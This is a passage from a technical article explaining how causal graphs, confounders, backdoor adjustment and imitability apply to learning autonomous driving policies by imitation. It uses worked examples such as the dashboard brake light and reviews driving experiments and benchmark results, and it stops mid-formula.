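# Causal graphs as a basis for learning autonomous driving policies that generalise

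## Basic concepts of driving policies, imitation and causal graphs

A driving policy is the rule that maps what a car observes to what it does next. In an automated car, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, the intended route and the car's speed, and outputs either steering and braking commands or a short planned path. Engineers train many such networks to imitate recordings of people driving, but the networks can pick up correlations that hold in the recordings and no longer hold once the car drives itself. One proposed remedy is to draw a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities in the road scene influence which others, and to let the policy depend only on the quantities that the graph marks as safe to use.

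### Policies, experts and imitation

The car that the policy controls is the ego vehicle, and its speed, acceleration and recent motion are its ego status. At each time step t, the policy π receives an observation X_t and returns an action A_t = π(X_t). *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) traces the development from early networks, whose action was a steering angle computed directly from a camera image, to current end-to-end planners, whose action is a path planned from sensor data. These planners often contain recognisable structure, such as a bird's-eye view of the scene or a list of nearby vehicles, but they count as end-to-end because all of it is trained for the final driving behaviour.

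Imitation learning trains a policy, called the learner, on demonstrations instead of a stated reward. The driver who gives the demonstrations, whether a human or a program, is called the expert. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network until the average prediction error between π(X_t) and A_t over the recorded pairs (X_t, A_t) is small, just as one would train a network to label photographs. This objective does not include the expert's reasons for acting.

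Sometimes the data don't include the reasons for a driver's actions. The same view of a junction can precede a left turn on one day and a right turn on another because the driver's destination differs, and no camera records the destination. Guan and colleagues describe how later systems added a route command as an input for this reason. Expert programs in simulators raise a similar problem, because they may read the exact position of every vehicle, including those hidden behind a truck. A learner that has only cameras then sees the expert brake but not why.

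Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Behaviour cloning produces this shift even when the road and weather stay the same. If a small steering error leaves the car half a metre off centre, the recordings contain few examples of how to return, because the expert rarely drove there. The next error is then likely to be larger, and the car drifts further from anything in its training data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this process using the terms covariate shift and compounding errors, and presents DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as the extension of behaviour cloning designed to address it. In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for the states the learner reached, and these examples are added to the training set.

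### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recorded drive. At each moment the policy receives the recorded observation, and the tester compares the policy's output with what the expert did. The output does not affect later observations. Typical scores measure the distance between the predicted path and the driven one, either averaged along the path or taken at its end point. In a closed-loop test the policy drives, usually in a simulator, so its actions change what it sees next. The scores count completed routes, collisions and traffic violations.

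Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give conflicting results for the same policy. Guan and colleagues give several reasons. The most important here is that an open-loop test examines the policy in situations the expert encountered, while a closed-loop test examines it in situations that its own actions lead to. Open-loop scores also penalise safe paths that differ from the recorded one. Closed-loop scores, however, depend on how realistic the simulator is and on the low-level controller that turns a path into steering. Some benchmarks fall between the two. NAVSIM, for example, takes real sensor logs and scores a planned path for safety and progress, while the surrounding traffic follows the recording without reacting to the ego vehicle. Guan and colleagues report that such scores track closed-loop results better than plain distance errors do, though some methods still rank differently.

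### Structural causal models and causal graphs

A policy's own driving changes the data it receives, so a description of the recorded correlations is too little to predict what it will do. Structural causal models supply the rest. The standard definition comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as a tuple of four parts ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is a set of background variables that arise outside the model. V is the set of variables inside it. F contains one function for each variable in V,

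v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i),

where pa_i stands for the values of that variable's direct causes, its "parents", and u_i for the background variables that affect it. P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables. The sign ← is an assignment and runs one way only.

Take a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four variables: rain R, windscreen wipers W, approach speed S (slow or fast), and F, whether the car overruns the stop line.

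- R ← U_R
- W ← R
- S ← f_S(R, U_S)
- F ← f_F(S, R, U_F)

The wipers are automatic and respond to rain. Speed depends on the rain and on how much of a hurry the driver is in (U_S). An overrun depends on speed, whether the road is wet, and other factors such as the tyres (U_F).

The causal graph of this model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: R → W, R → S, R → F and S → F. The graph leaves out much of what is in the model, such as whether rain makes drivers slower or faster, and by how much. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from W to S assumes that wipers do not affect speed, while including one would only allow for an effect, which could be zero. A dashed double-headed arrow between two variables represents an unrecorded shared cause.

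An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged, which removes the arrows into X. An invented example shows how this differs from observation. It rains on 20% of approaches, and drivers go slowly on 90% of wet approaches and 10% of dry ones. In the recordings, P(slow | wipers on) = 0.9, because the wipers run only when it rains. If an engineer switches the wipers on by hand regardless of the weather, this does not affect how drivers behave, so P(slow | do(wipers on)) is the overall share of slow approaches, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

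An intervention can also replace a variable's function with a rule instead of a constant. Putting a learned policy π in charge of a car is an intervention of this kind, because π replaces the function by which the expert chose actions. The distribution of any variable downstream of the action may then change even though no other function has changed, so a learner can cause its own distribution shift. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a related limit for a standard class of sequential decision models in which unrecorded factors influence both actions and outcomes. Two such models can produce identical recorded transitions and rewards but differ under intervention, so more hours of recording would not be enough to determine which model is true.

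### Confounders, colliders and paths

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Rain, for example, confounds wiper use and speed because it leads drivers to turn on the wipers and to slow down. A correlation between a variable and the expert's action is spurious if the variable is not a cause of that action. A policy that slowed down whenever the wipers ran would rely on a spurious correlation.

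One can find such correlations by inspecting the graph. A path between two variables is a chain of arrows, pointing in either direction, that links them without visiting any variable twice. A path is open if it can carry correlation and blocked otherwise. The path W ← R → S is open, but conditioning on rain, that is, looking at wet and dry approaches separately, blocks it. Among wet approaches the wipers always run, so their state gives no further information about speed. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a causal chain also blocks the path. If a red signal causes a queue and the queue causes the ego vehicle to brake, then once the queue is known, the colour of the signal gives no further information about braking, provided the signal affects braking only through the queue.

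Conditioning has the opposite effect on a collider, which is a variable on a path with arrows into it from both sides. Suppose a queue forms either because the signal is red or because a delivery van blocks the lane (signal → queue ← van). Signals and vans are unrelated over the day as a whole, so the path starts out blocked. Conditioning on the queue opens the path, because when there is a queue, a green signal makes a van almost certain. Conditioning on an effect of the queue, such as the brake lights of its last car, also opens the path.

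Pearl's general rule, called d-separation, covers all these cases. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in Z, or a collider that is outside Z and has no descendant in Z (a descendant is anything reachable by following arrows forward). If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. Inferring the graph from independences in the data requires a further assumption, faithfulness. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) states this as the condition that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

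### Backdoor adjustment

Under some conditions recordings alone do reveal the effect of an intervention. The trouble in estimating the effect of X on Y comes from backdoor paths, those that begin with an arrow into X. A set Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the pair (X, Y) if no member of Z is a descendant of X and if Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y. In that case

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

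The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs from the interventional probability only in how it weights each circumstance z. The conditional probability weights z by how often it occurs in the recordings when x does, while the interventional probability weights z by how often it occurs overall.

At the pedestrian crossing the weights decide the answer. Keep the invented shares above and add invented rates of overrunning the line:

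| Approach | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 5% |
| Fast | 2% | 20% |

Slow driving is safer on both wet and dry roads. Yet overall, the recordings show overruns on 3.8% of slow approaches and only 2.5% of fast ones, because about 69% of the slow approaches were in the rain and under 3% of the fast ones were. Rain satisfies the backdoor criterion because it blocks the only backdoor path, S ← R → F. Adjusting for rain gives overrun rates of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8% for do(slow) and 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6% for do(fast). A planner that chose its speed by the raw rates would therefore drive fast, even though that is more dangerous.

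The formula requires that somebody recorded the rain and that every combination of speed and weather occurs in the data. If nobody ever drove fast in the wet, the 20% is unknown and the formula cannot be evaluated. In imitation, the task is to choose the inputs for a whole policy rather than to estimate the effect of one action. The adjustment set is then the set of observed variables that the policy should condition on so that hidden common causes do not bias it. A variant of the rule above, the π-backdoor criterion, is used to choose this set.

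### The brake light

Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes a hypothetical case of two identical networks trained by behaviour cloning. One network's input images show the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other's are the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other network has learned to brake only when that light is on.

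The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. A hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road, is present in 10% of time steps and persists to the next step with probability 0.9. For the share to stay at 10%, a new hazard must appear after one in every 90 clear steps. The expert brakes exactly when a hazard is present, and the dashboard light shows whether the car braked at the previous step. With H for the hazard, A for braking and L for the light, the functions are A_t ← H_t and L_t ← A_{t−1}. On average, 1,000 recorded steps divide up as follows.

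| | Hazard now, expert brakes | No hazard, expert does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 90 | 10 |
| Light off | 10 | 890 |

The top row gives P(brake | light on) = 90/100 = 0.9, but no arrow runs from the light to the expert's braking. The correlation travels along the path L_t ← A_{t−1} ← H_{t−1} → H_t → A_t, on which the earlier hazard is the confounder. P(brake | do(light on)) is the probability that the expert would brake if a mechanic wired the light to stay on. This would cut the arrow from A_{t−1} to L_t, but the pedestrians would behave as before and the expert would still brake whenever one is present, so the probability is P(H_t = 1) = 0.1. The backdoor formula, with the current hazard as Z, gives the same figure from the recordings. The expert brakes with probability 1 if there is a hazard and 0 if there is none, whatever the light shows, so the formula gives 1 × 0.1 + 0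 × 0.9 = 0.1. Conditioning on the light being on instead weights the hazard and no-hazard cases by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.9.

In an open-loop test, a policy that copies the light (A_t ← L_t) agrees with the expert on 90 + 890 = 980 of 1,000 steps, or 98%. Its 20 errors are the ten steps on which a hazard first appears and the ten on which one has just gone. In closed loop, the light shows the policy's own last action, so A_t = L_t = A_{t−1}. A car that starts with the light off therefore never brakes, even on the 100 hazard steps, and one that starts with the light on never stops braking.

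A policy that responded to the hazard itself would match every recorded action. Training can still produce a policy that relies on the light, probably because a light is easier to detect than a pedestrian. If the network's hazard detector is still wrong on 5% of frames, the light is the better single predictor. Testing on further recordings will not reveal the mistake, because the same correlation holds in them.

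de Haan and colleagues draw a general conclusion. They treat any shift in what the policy observes as an intervention on the observation, and argue that a policy is robust to such shifts if it models P(A | do(X)) correctly, which requires it to rely on the true causes of the expert's actions alone; their own method searches for those causes among candidate graphs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis. It holds that their account confuses causality with covariate shift, and that the damage comes from feedback: some inputs nearly reveal the previous action, the learner leans on them, and its errors then return as inputs. The remedy it proposes is to measure the resulting shift and correct for it directly.

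A small change to the example separates the two accounts. In the new version, a roadside sign replaces the dashboard light, and a separate sensor switches it on one step after a hazard appears and off one step after the hazard goes. The expert ignores the sign, so it is just as spurious as the light, and the recorded table is identical. But the car's own braking does not affect the sign. A policy that copies the sign brakes one step late each time and still agrees with the expert on 98% of steps in closed loop, but it fails in a town that has no such signs. Feedback therefore explains why the light ruins the policy as soon as it drives, while the causal graph shows that both the light and the sign are unsafe inputs.

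### What "generalise" can mean

The sign and the light fail under different kinds of change, and a claim that a policy generalises is incomplete unless the kind of change is specified. Four kinds matter for driving, and each alters a different part of the structural causal model.

A policy may have to handle states that result from the learner's own actions. In this case, only the function that determines the ego vehicle's action has changed, from the expert's to the learner's, while the roads, weather and sensors are the same as in the training data. The dashboard light is an example of this kind of failure.

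A driving policy may have to cope with new towns or weather. These change the distribution of background variables, and sometimes functions such as the one that relates speed to braking distance. If only the distribution changes, part of what was learned from the recordings remains usable. Suppose it rains on 60% of approaches in the new town and the overrun rates for each surface stay the same. Updating P(z) in the backdoor formula then gives an overrun probability of 3.4% for do(slow) and 12.8% for do(fast), without any new recordings of overruns.

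Changing the sensors changes the function that maps the scene to the observation, but not the scene itself. Mounting a camera higher, installing a new lidar unit and masking the dashboard all have this effect.

The last kind of change is in other drivers' behaviour, where the functions that govern the surrounding vehicles differ. For example, drivers leave a gap for a merging car in one city but close it in another. Non-reactive tests can examine this only in part, because their traffic never responds to the ego vehicle.

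Success on one of the four is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, DAgger collects expert actions for the states the learner reaches, but if all those states are in one town, it provides no examples from another. Average scores can also hide the problem. Guan and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator that compares the same policy with and without a controlled shift. Strong models sometimes perform much worse under the shift.

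### Four positions on how much causal knowledge is needed

Zeng and colleagues sort causal methods for learning policies by whether the causal structure is given or has to be learned. Work on driving covers a wider range, from methods that use a complete causal graph to methods that use none.

The most demanding position is that people who understand the scene must specify the graph in advance, including hidden common causes. A graphical criterion then determines whether imitation can succeed and on which inputs. Others hold that a list of candidate causes is enough to begin with, because interventions, such as queries to the expert or trial drives, can reveal which of them affect the expert's actions. A third group builds only some causal knowledge into an end-to-end planner, such as the suspicion that ego status offers a shortcut, and leaves the rest to training. The least demanding view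 is that no graph is needed, because a policy trained in closed loop is trained on the consequences of its own actions and can unlearn correlations that fail there.

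## Why policies copied from expert drivers fail

The four positions rest on different explanations of what goes wrong when a network copies an expert. Much of the evidence their supporters cite comes from driving experiments in 2018 and 2019, on networks that newer planners have replaced. Tests from 2026 show that a related weakness persists in the benchmarks researchers now use to rank the newer planners.

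### Driving experiments from 2018 and 2019

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game's navigation program was the expert and supplied 2.5 million training frames. Each policy received the forward camera image and an overhead drawing of the vehicles and pedestrians detected in that image, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. In one version, the drawing also showed the path the ego vehicle had just driven. The team then tested the policies at eight locations that were not in the training data. The game's program took over whenever a car had not moved for 30 seconds.

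| | Without past path | With past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out expert driving | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability the policy gave to the expert's action rose from about 37% to 43%. The version that predicted the expert better drove about half as far between interventions and collided almost twice as often.

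The collision rates varied a lot between runs (±2.55 without the path and ±5.72 with it), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction was the same when the team drew the overhead view with north at the top instead of the direction of travel. Adding the path improved perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 but raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60. Wang and colleagues blame behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data, while de Haan and colleagues later reprinted the figures as strong evidence of causal confusion. Neither explanation neatly fits the result of adding a coarse road map, which holds no record of past actions but also raised collisions somewhat, to 4.12, without improving prediction.

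Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, described an "inertia problem" in which cars stop and do not start again. They worked in the CARLA simulator, where an expert program with access to exact positions produced 100 hours of driving. Their network received one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so zero speed predicts zero throttle.

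Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of runs that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of data. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, including dense traffic. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since extra hours mostly repeat the most common behaviour.

Leaving out the speed would remove the shortcut, but a policy that sees a single image needs the speed to know whether to accelerate or brake. The team instead trained the network to also predict the speed from the image, which pushes it to extract visual cues such as free space and traffic light colour. In an unseen town with unseen weather, the share of completed runs rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

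*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that researchers should study inertia and collisions together, because a method that speeds the car up to overcome inertia can also make it hit other vehicles. Codevilla and colleagues had already found that this trade-off can arise by chance. They trained two networks that differed only in the random seed, and one collided more while the other stopped more, even when there was no hazard. Researchers who compare methods using one training run each could therefore mistake the effect of the seed for an improvement.

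Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, dealt with a similar shortcut in real recordings at the self-driving car company Waymo. Their network received an overhead drawing of the map, the signals, other road users and the trail of the ego vehicle's past positions. They explain that such a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail already shows the car slowing down. Once the network drives, the trail comes from its own output, so the slowing never begins. They therefore used a form of dropout, deleting all of the trail except the current position in half of the training examples, so that the network had to learn when to stop from the rest of the scene.

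A model trained by plain imitation on 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving, still got stuck behind vehicles parked on narrow streets or hit them. Bansal and colleagues added invented paths to the training, in which the car strayed from its route by up to half a metre and up to 60 degrees and then returned smoothly. They also added penalties for predicted collisions. The resulting model drove a real car.

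### Ego status in benchmark scores

Public benchmarks have rewarded the same shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that a planner given only ego status could reach state-of-the-art open-loop scores on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives on which most planners were then tested. Much of nuScenes is simple, straight driving, in which a car's current motion largely determines where it will be a few seconds later. Li and colleagues argued that the scores are a poor measure of whether a planner perceives the road.

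NAVSIM leaves out near-trivial scenes in an attempt to close this loophole. On its first version, a simple network given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, August 2026) revisits the problem by replacing a camera-based planner's view of the current scene with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The planner is DrivoR. The stored features can show the shape of the road or that a crossing is usually busy, but not whether a pedestrian is on it now.

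| Test and score | Cameras | Memories only | Ego status only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with road users inserted | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

Without seeing traffic, the planner scored less than three points lower on NAVSIMv1. This benchmark queries a planner once and scores the next four seconds, and the ego status at that moment comes from the human driver. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes where the planner stopped for a crossing or a red light although it could see neither pedestrians nor signals. In most, the human had already begun to brake, so the planner only had to continue braking. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark, each drive starts from a standstill, so ego status provides no such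 hint.

RealEngine, a simulator built from real scenes, offers the cleanest comparison because its open-loop and closed-loop tests have the same short horizon. The score of the planner with memories fell from 87.1 to 72.3 when its own motion replaced the recorded motion, while the score of the version with cameras did not fall, but the comparison covers only 14 scenes. Closed-loop testing also fails to expose the shortcut if the roads are easy. On HUGSIM-nuScenes, whose scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, the planner with memories scored 32.2 and the one with cameras scored 36.4.

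These experiments show which failings a benchmark does not penalise, but they do not show that DrivoR ignores the traffic when it has cameras. The network also does not seem to have memorised the test locations, since removing Pittsburgh from the training data slightly improved the camera version's score there.

Stalling also remains a practical problem. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the learned planner VAD unchanged and added a layer that adjusts its paths to favour progress and avoid predicted conflicts. On Bench2Drive, route completion rose from 55.69 to 71.51 and collisions fell from 117 to 97. An engineer can therefore reduce these failures without establishing what caused them.

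### Three diagnoses

One explanation is that the expert responds to something the learner cannot see:

recorded observation ← hidden cause → expert's action

Suppose a driver feels that the road is frosty and slows down. No sensor records the road's grip, but frost also whitens the roofs in the camera image. A learner may then slow down for white roofs, including painted ones in a warm town. If the frost were not visible in the image, its effect on the driver would look like noise, and the learner could only average over it.

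*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) attributes such gaps to incomplete logs and to expert knowledge that the logs don't record. Shao's recommendation is nearly the opposite of the advice to delete past motion. Shao wants the learner to use the history of the drive, because earlier events can reveal the hidden variable, and to correct for the confounding noise with a statistical method related to instrumental variables.

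The case for deleting it rests on a second diagnosis, that the learner's inputs carry traces of past actions:

trace ← previous action ← previous scene → current scene → current action

The dashboard brake light, the speed and the trail in ChauffeurNet are all traces of the expert's earlier actions. de Haan and colleagues describe the general case, in which the previous observation and action together influence every part of the current observation, but only some of those parts influence the expert. The other parts can still predict the expert's action.

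An invented example shows how good prediction can lead to the inertia problem. A policy receives the car's speed and the output of a signal detector that is right 90% of the time. The expert pulls away as soon as the light turns green, so few of the recorded steps at a standstill have a green light. Suppose the light is green on 50 of 1,000 such steps and red on the other 950. The detector shows green on 45 of the green steps and, wrongly, on 95 of the red ones. When it shows green to a stationary car, the expert therefore pulls away on only 45 of 140 steps, or 32%. A policy that picks the likelier action stays put. It agrees with the expert on 95% of the stationary steps, but on the road it never leaves its first red light. Ten times as many recordings would not change the policy's choice, because the proportion would still be 32%.

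The third diagnosis involves no misleading input at all:

state → action → next state → next action

A copied policy can fail even when every arrow in the causal graph is genuine and the policy depends on exactly the right variables. The recordings contain too few examples of drivers recovering from mistakes, so the policy's errors compound. DAgger addresses this problem, and Bansal and colleagues added synthetic departures from the expert's path to supply the missing examples.

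### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, regard the second diagnosis as a special case of the third. They object to the causal account because a confounder biases a prediction only if it is missing from the inputs, and they could find no missing variable in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. If the inputs contain everything the expert responds to, then P(A | X) and P(A | do(X)) are equal, and behaviour cloning finds the right policy given unlimited data that cover every situation. They therefore attribute the failures to a shortage of data or a model that cannot represent the expert, and argue that feedback makes the resulting errors worse.

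The worst-case result depends on the number of steps T and the policy's error rate ε on states the expert visits. Behaviour cloning can add up to T²ε to the total loss, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. An interactive expert, as in DAgger, reduces this bound to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second, T is 600. If ε is 0.1% and the loss counts disagreements with the expert, so that u = 1, the bounds are 360 wrong steps for behaviour cloning and 0.6 for DAgger.

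Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes between and around these bounds:

- In the easy regime, the learner's model class contains the expert's policy. Enough data can bring ε to zero, and plain behaviour cloning works.
- In the hard regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. The T²ε bound is then unavoidable without an interactive expert.
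- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy either, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. The learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, and behaviour cloning costs at most TCuε. With C = 20, that is 12 wrong steps in the example above.

ALICE, a family of methods proposed for the Goldilocks regime, needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert. The simplest version runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more often it visits each state than the expert did, weights the recorded examples accordingly, and retrains. If the estimates are accurate, the learner's total error grows with T instead of T².

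The stationary car shows why reweighting can work. A car that never pulls away will encounter red and green about equally often if the two phases are equally long. Weighting the recorded steps to match makes green as common as red, so the detector's green readings are correct 90% of the time instead of 32%. The retrained policy then pulls away, without any new demonstrations.

The theory has less experimental support than mathematical support. Spencer and colleagues tested behaviour cloning on seven standard control tasks, none of which involved driving in traffic, and it came close to the expert on nearly all of them. They conclude that these benchmarks lie in the easy regime. This supports their criticism of earlier experiments, but it also meant the tests could not show that ALICE improves on behaviour cloning. They believe that many real problems are in the Goldilocks regime, but describe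 this as speculation. Driving fits that regime only partly. Waymo's recordings contained no real collisions, so the expert's data does not cover anything a learner does just after one, and reweighting existing examples cannot supply the missing ones.

They also concede a point to the causal side. If a confounder really is unobserved, the policy performs badly even with infinite data.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

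Such a hidden variable can create a further problem even if a model predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and opens the right box. A model learns from many such episodes without being told the location. When it observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

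When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about the prize's location, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates its beliefs on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Let θ be the location and a the choice. The expert's choice depends on θ, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. The model's choice does not depend on θ, which means that the arrow from θ to a is gone, and P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2. Over a longer sequence with a fixed θ, a model that watches an expert should update its beliefs by

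P(θ) × ∏ P(a_t | θ, past) × P(o_t | θ, past, a_t),

where o_t is what it observes after action a_t. A model that acts for itself should drop the first factor in the product. It can learn about θ from the consequences of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

The same error could affect the driver in the frost. Suppose a policy with a memory has learned that experts drive slowly on frosty roads and faster on dry ones. It starts with no information about the road and happens to drive slowly. If it treats its own low speed as evidence of frost, it will keep driving slowly even when the road is dry. If it instead treats the speed as an intervention, its estimate of the road's condition stays uncertain until other evidence, such as wheel slip, indicates how much grip there is.

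Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a gambling task in which one of five arms pays best and the expert knows which. They ran the task three times under each rule, with 20 rounds per run. Models that treated their past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of those runs, the model chose arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds although it seldom paid. Models that treated their choices as interventions tried several arms and ended each run on the best one. These runs illustrate the mechanism, but three are too few to measure how often it occurs, and the task is much simpler than driving.

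Applying the rule requires knowing the causal structure. If the prize were placed in response to the choice, the choice would be good evidence of its location. The problem also shrinks when observations reveal θ, so a car with good enough sensors may rarely meet it. Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a model to treat its actions as interventions, if the error signal is counterfactual. An expert can provide such a signal by saying what they would have done in the learner's situation.

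### What would repair each failure

| Proposed repair | Hidden cause | Trace of past actions | States absent from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More recordings of the same kind | No help once the averages are accurate | Helps only if the inputs show the true cause clearly | Little help, because experts rarely stray |
| A better model class | Helps if other inputs or the history reveal the cause | Helps if the model reads the true cause more accurately | Makes the first error rarer, but supplies no recovery examples |
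| An interactive expert | Corrects average behaviour, but cannot make the cause visible | Helps, because the trace no longer predicts the expert's answers | Helps directly |
| A causal graph | Shows whether the available inputs suffice | Shows which inputs to distrust | Little help by itself |

A few of these entries depend on details. In the stationary-car example, a detector that was right more than 95% of the time would make pulling away the more likely action, and the trace would do no further harm. This may be why Spencer and colleagues got reasonable results when they repeated some of de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and other model classes. An interactive expert helps less when a cause is hidden, because the expert may give different answers to identical inputs. Spencer and colleagues warn that hiding variables from the learner can make a task unsolvable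 even for DAgger.

Even a correct causal graph has limits. Speed would appear in it as an effect of the expert's earlier actions, but speed also determines how hard the car must brake for the next bend. Removing speed from the policy's inputs therefore removes useful information along with the shortcut. A policy with perfectly chosen inputs also still has to learn what to do when the car is half a metre from the centre of its lane.

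An engineer can diagnose a failure by changing one thing at a time. With a simulated expert, the engineer can give the learner the variables that only the expert had. If the failures disappear, a hidden cause was responsible. To look for a trace, the engineer can edit the speed or past path in the input while keeping the scene fixed, then compare the policy's response with the expert's. To test for missing recovery examples, the engineer can start the car off centre while keeping all inputs accurate. If the policy drives well from the expert's states but fails from these, the training data lacked recovery examples.

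Some existing results narrow the possible explanations. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the version given the past path drove worse. A hidden cause cannot explain this, because adding the path hid nothing from the learner. A general lack of recovery examples is also an unlikely reason, because both versions trained on data that included recoveries from random disturbances every 30 seconds. The RealEngine result is more direct evidence of a trace, because the planner's score fell when its own motion replaced a human's recorded motion.

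Wang and colleagues' result may also have another explanation. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that each additional input spreads the same recordings over more combinations, so the car is more likely to meet one that the data barely cover. This would also fit the mild harm from the road map. de Haan and colleagues accounted for this in their simpler control tasks by giving one policy the previous action and the other random noise in its place, so that both had the same number of inputs. The policy with noise approached the expert's performance as demonstrations increased, while the policy with the previous action needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. Wang and colleagues ran no such control. In their simulator, it would mean drawing the past path of an unrelated drive, which keeps the extra input but removes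 the trace.

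## Learning a policy from a causal graph that is given

Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor, Kangrui Ruan, Elias Bareinboim and their co-authors argue that an engineer must supply the causal graph before training starts, which is the most demanding of the four positions. They require the graph because recordings of an expert, however many there are, are not enough to determine which inputs are safe.

### Two roads with the same recordings

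In an invented example of the difficulty, a drone films 400 approaches to a slow vehicle on a motorway. It records whether the driver in the left lane brakes (W) and whether the expert brakes (X), but not whether the outcome (Y) is good.

| | Expert brakes | Expert does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Left car brakes | 100 | 0 |
| Left car does not brake | 100 | 200 |

On road A, the left driver has the better view and brakes exactly when there is a hazard. The expert watches the left car, always brakes when it does, and sometimes brakes needlessly. The outcome is good if the expert brakes for a hazard or carries on when there is none, which happens on 300 of the 400 approaches, or 75%. A policy that copies the expert's response to the left car also gets a good outcome on 75% of approaches, compared with 50% for a policy that ignores the left car and brakes half the time, as the expert does overall.

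On road B, both drivers respond to a light on the vehicle ahead that the drone cannot see. The light is on half the time, and the road is wet half the time, independently of the light. The expert brakes whenever the light is on, while the left driver brakes only if the light is on and the road is wet. The outcome is good if the expert brakes on a dry road or keeps going on a wet one, where braking risks a skid. The expert achieves a good outcome on 50% of approaches, as does a policy that ignores the left car and brakes half the time. A policy that copies the expert's response to the left car achieves 33%. When the left car does not brake, the expert never brakes on a wet road, because a wet road and a lit light would have made the left driver brake too. The policy has no information about the light or the road surface, so it brakes at random on a third of these approaches, including some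 wet ones.

The left car is therefore a necessary input on road A and a harmful one on road B. Including it raises the accuracy of predicting the expert's action from 50% to 75% on both roads, so a policy that uses it would score better on held-out recordings from either road. More recordings would produce the same table, so telling the two roads apart requires knowing which variables influence which.

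### Imitability and the π-backdoor criterion

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, make the problem precise with the notion of imitability. Fix a causal graph and a list of inputs the learner can observe. The expert's performance is imitable if the recorded distribution alone determines a policy π such that

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

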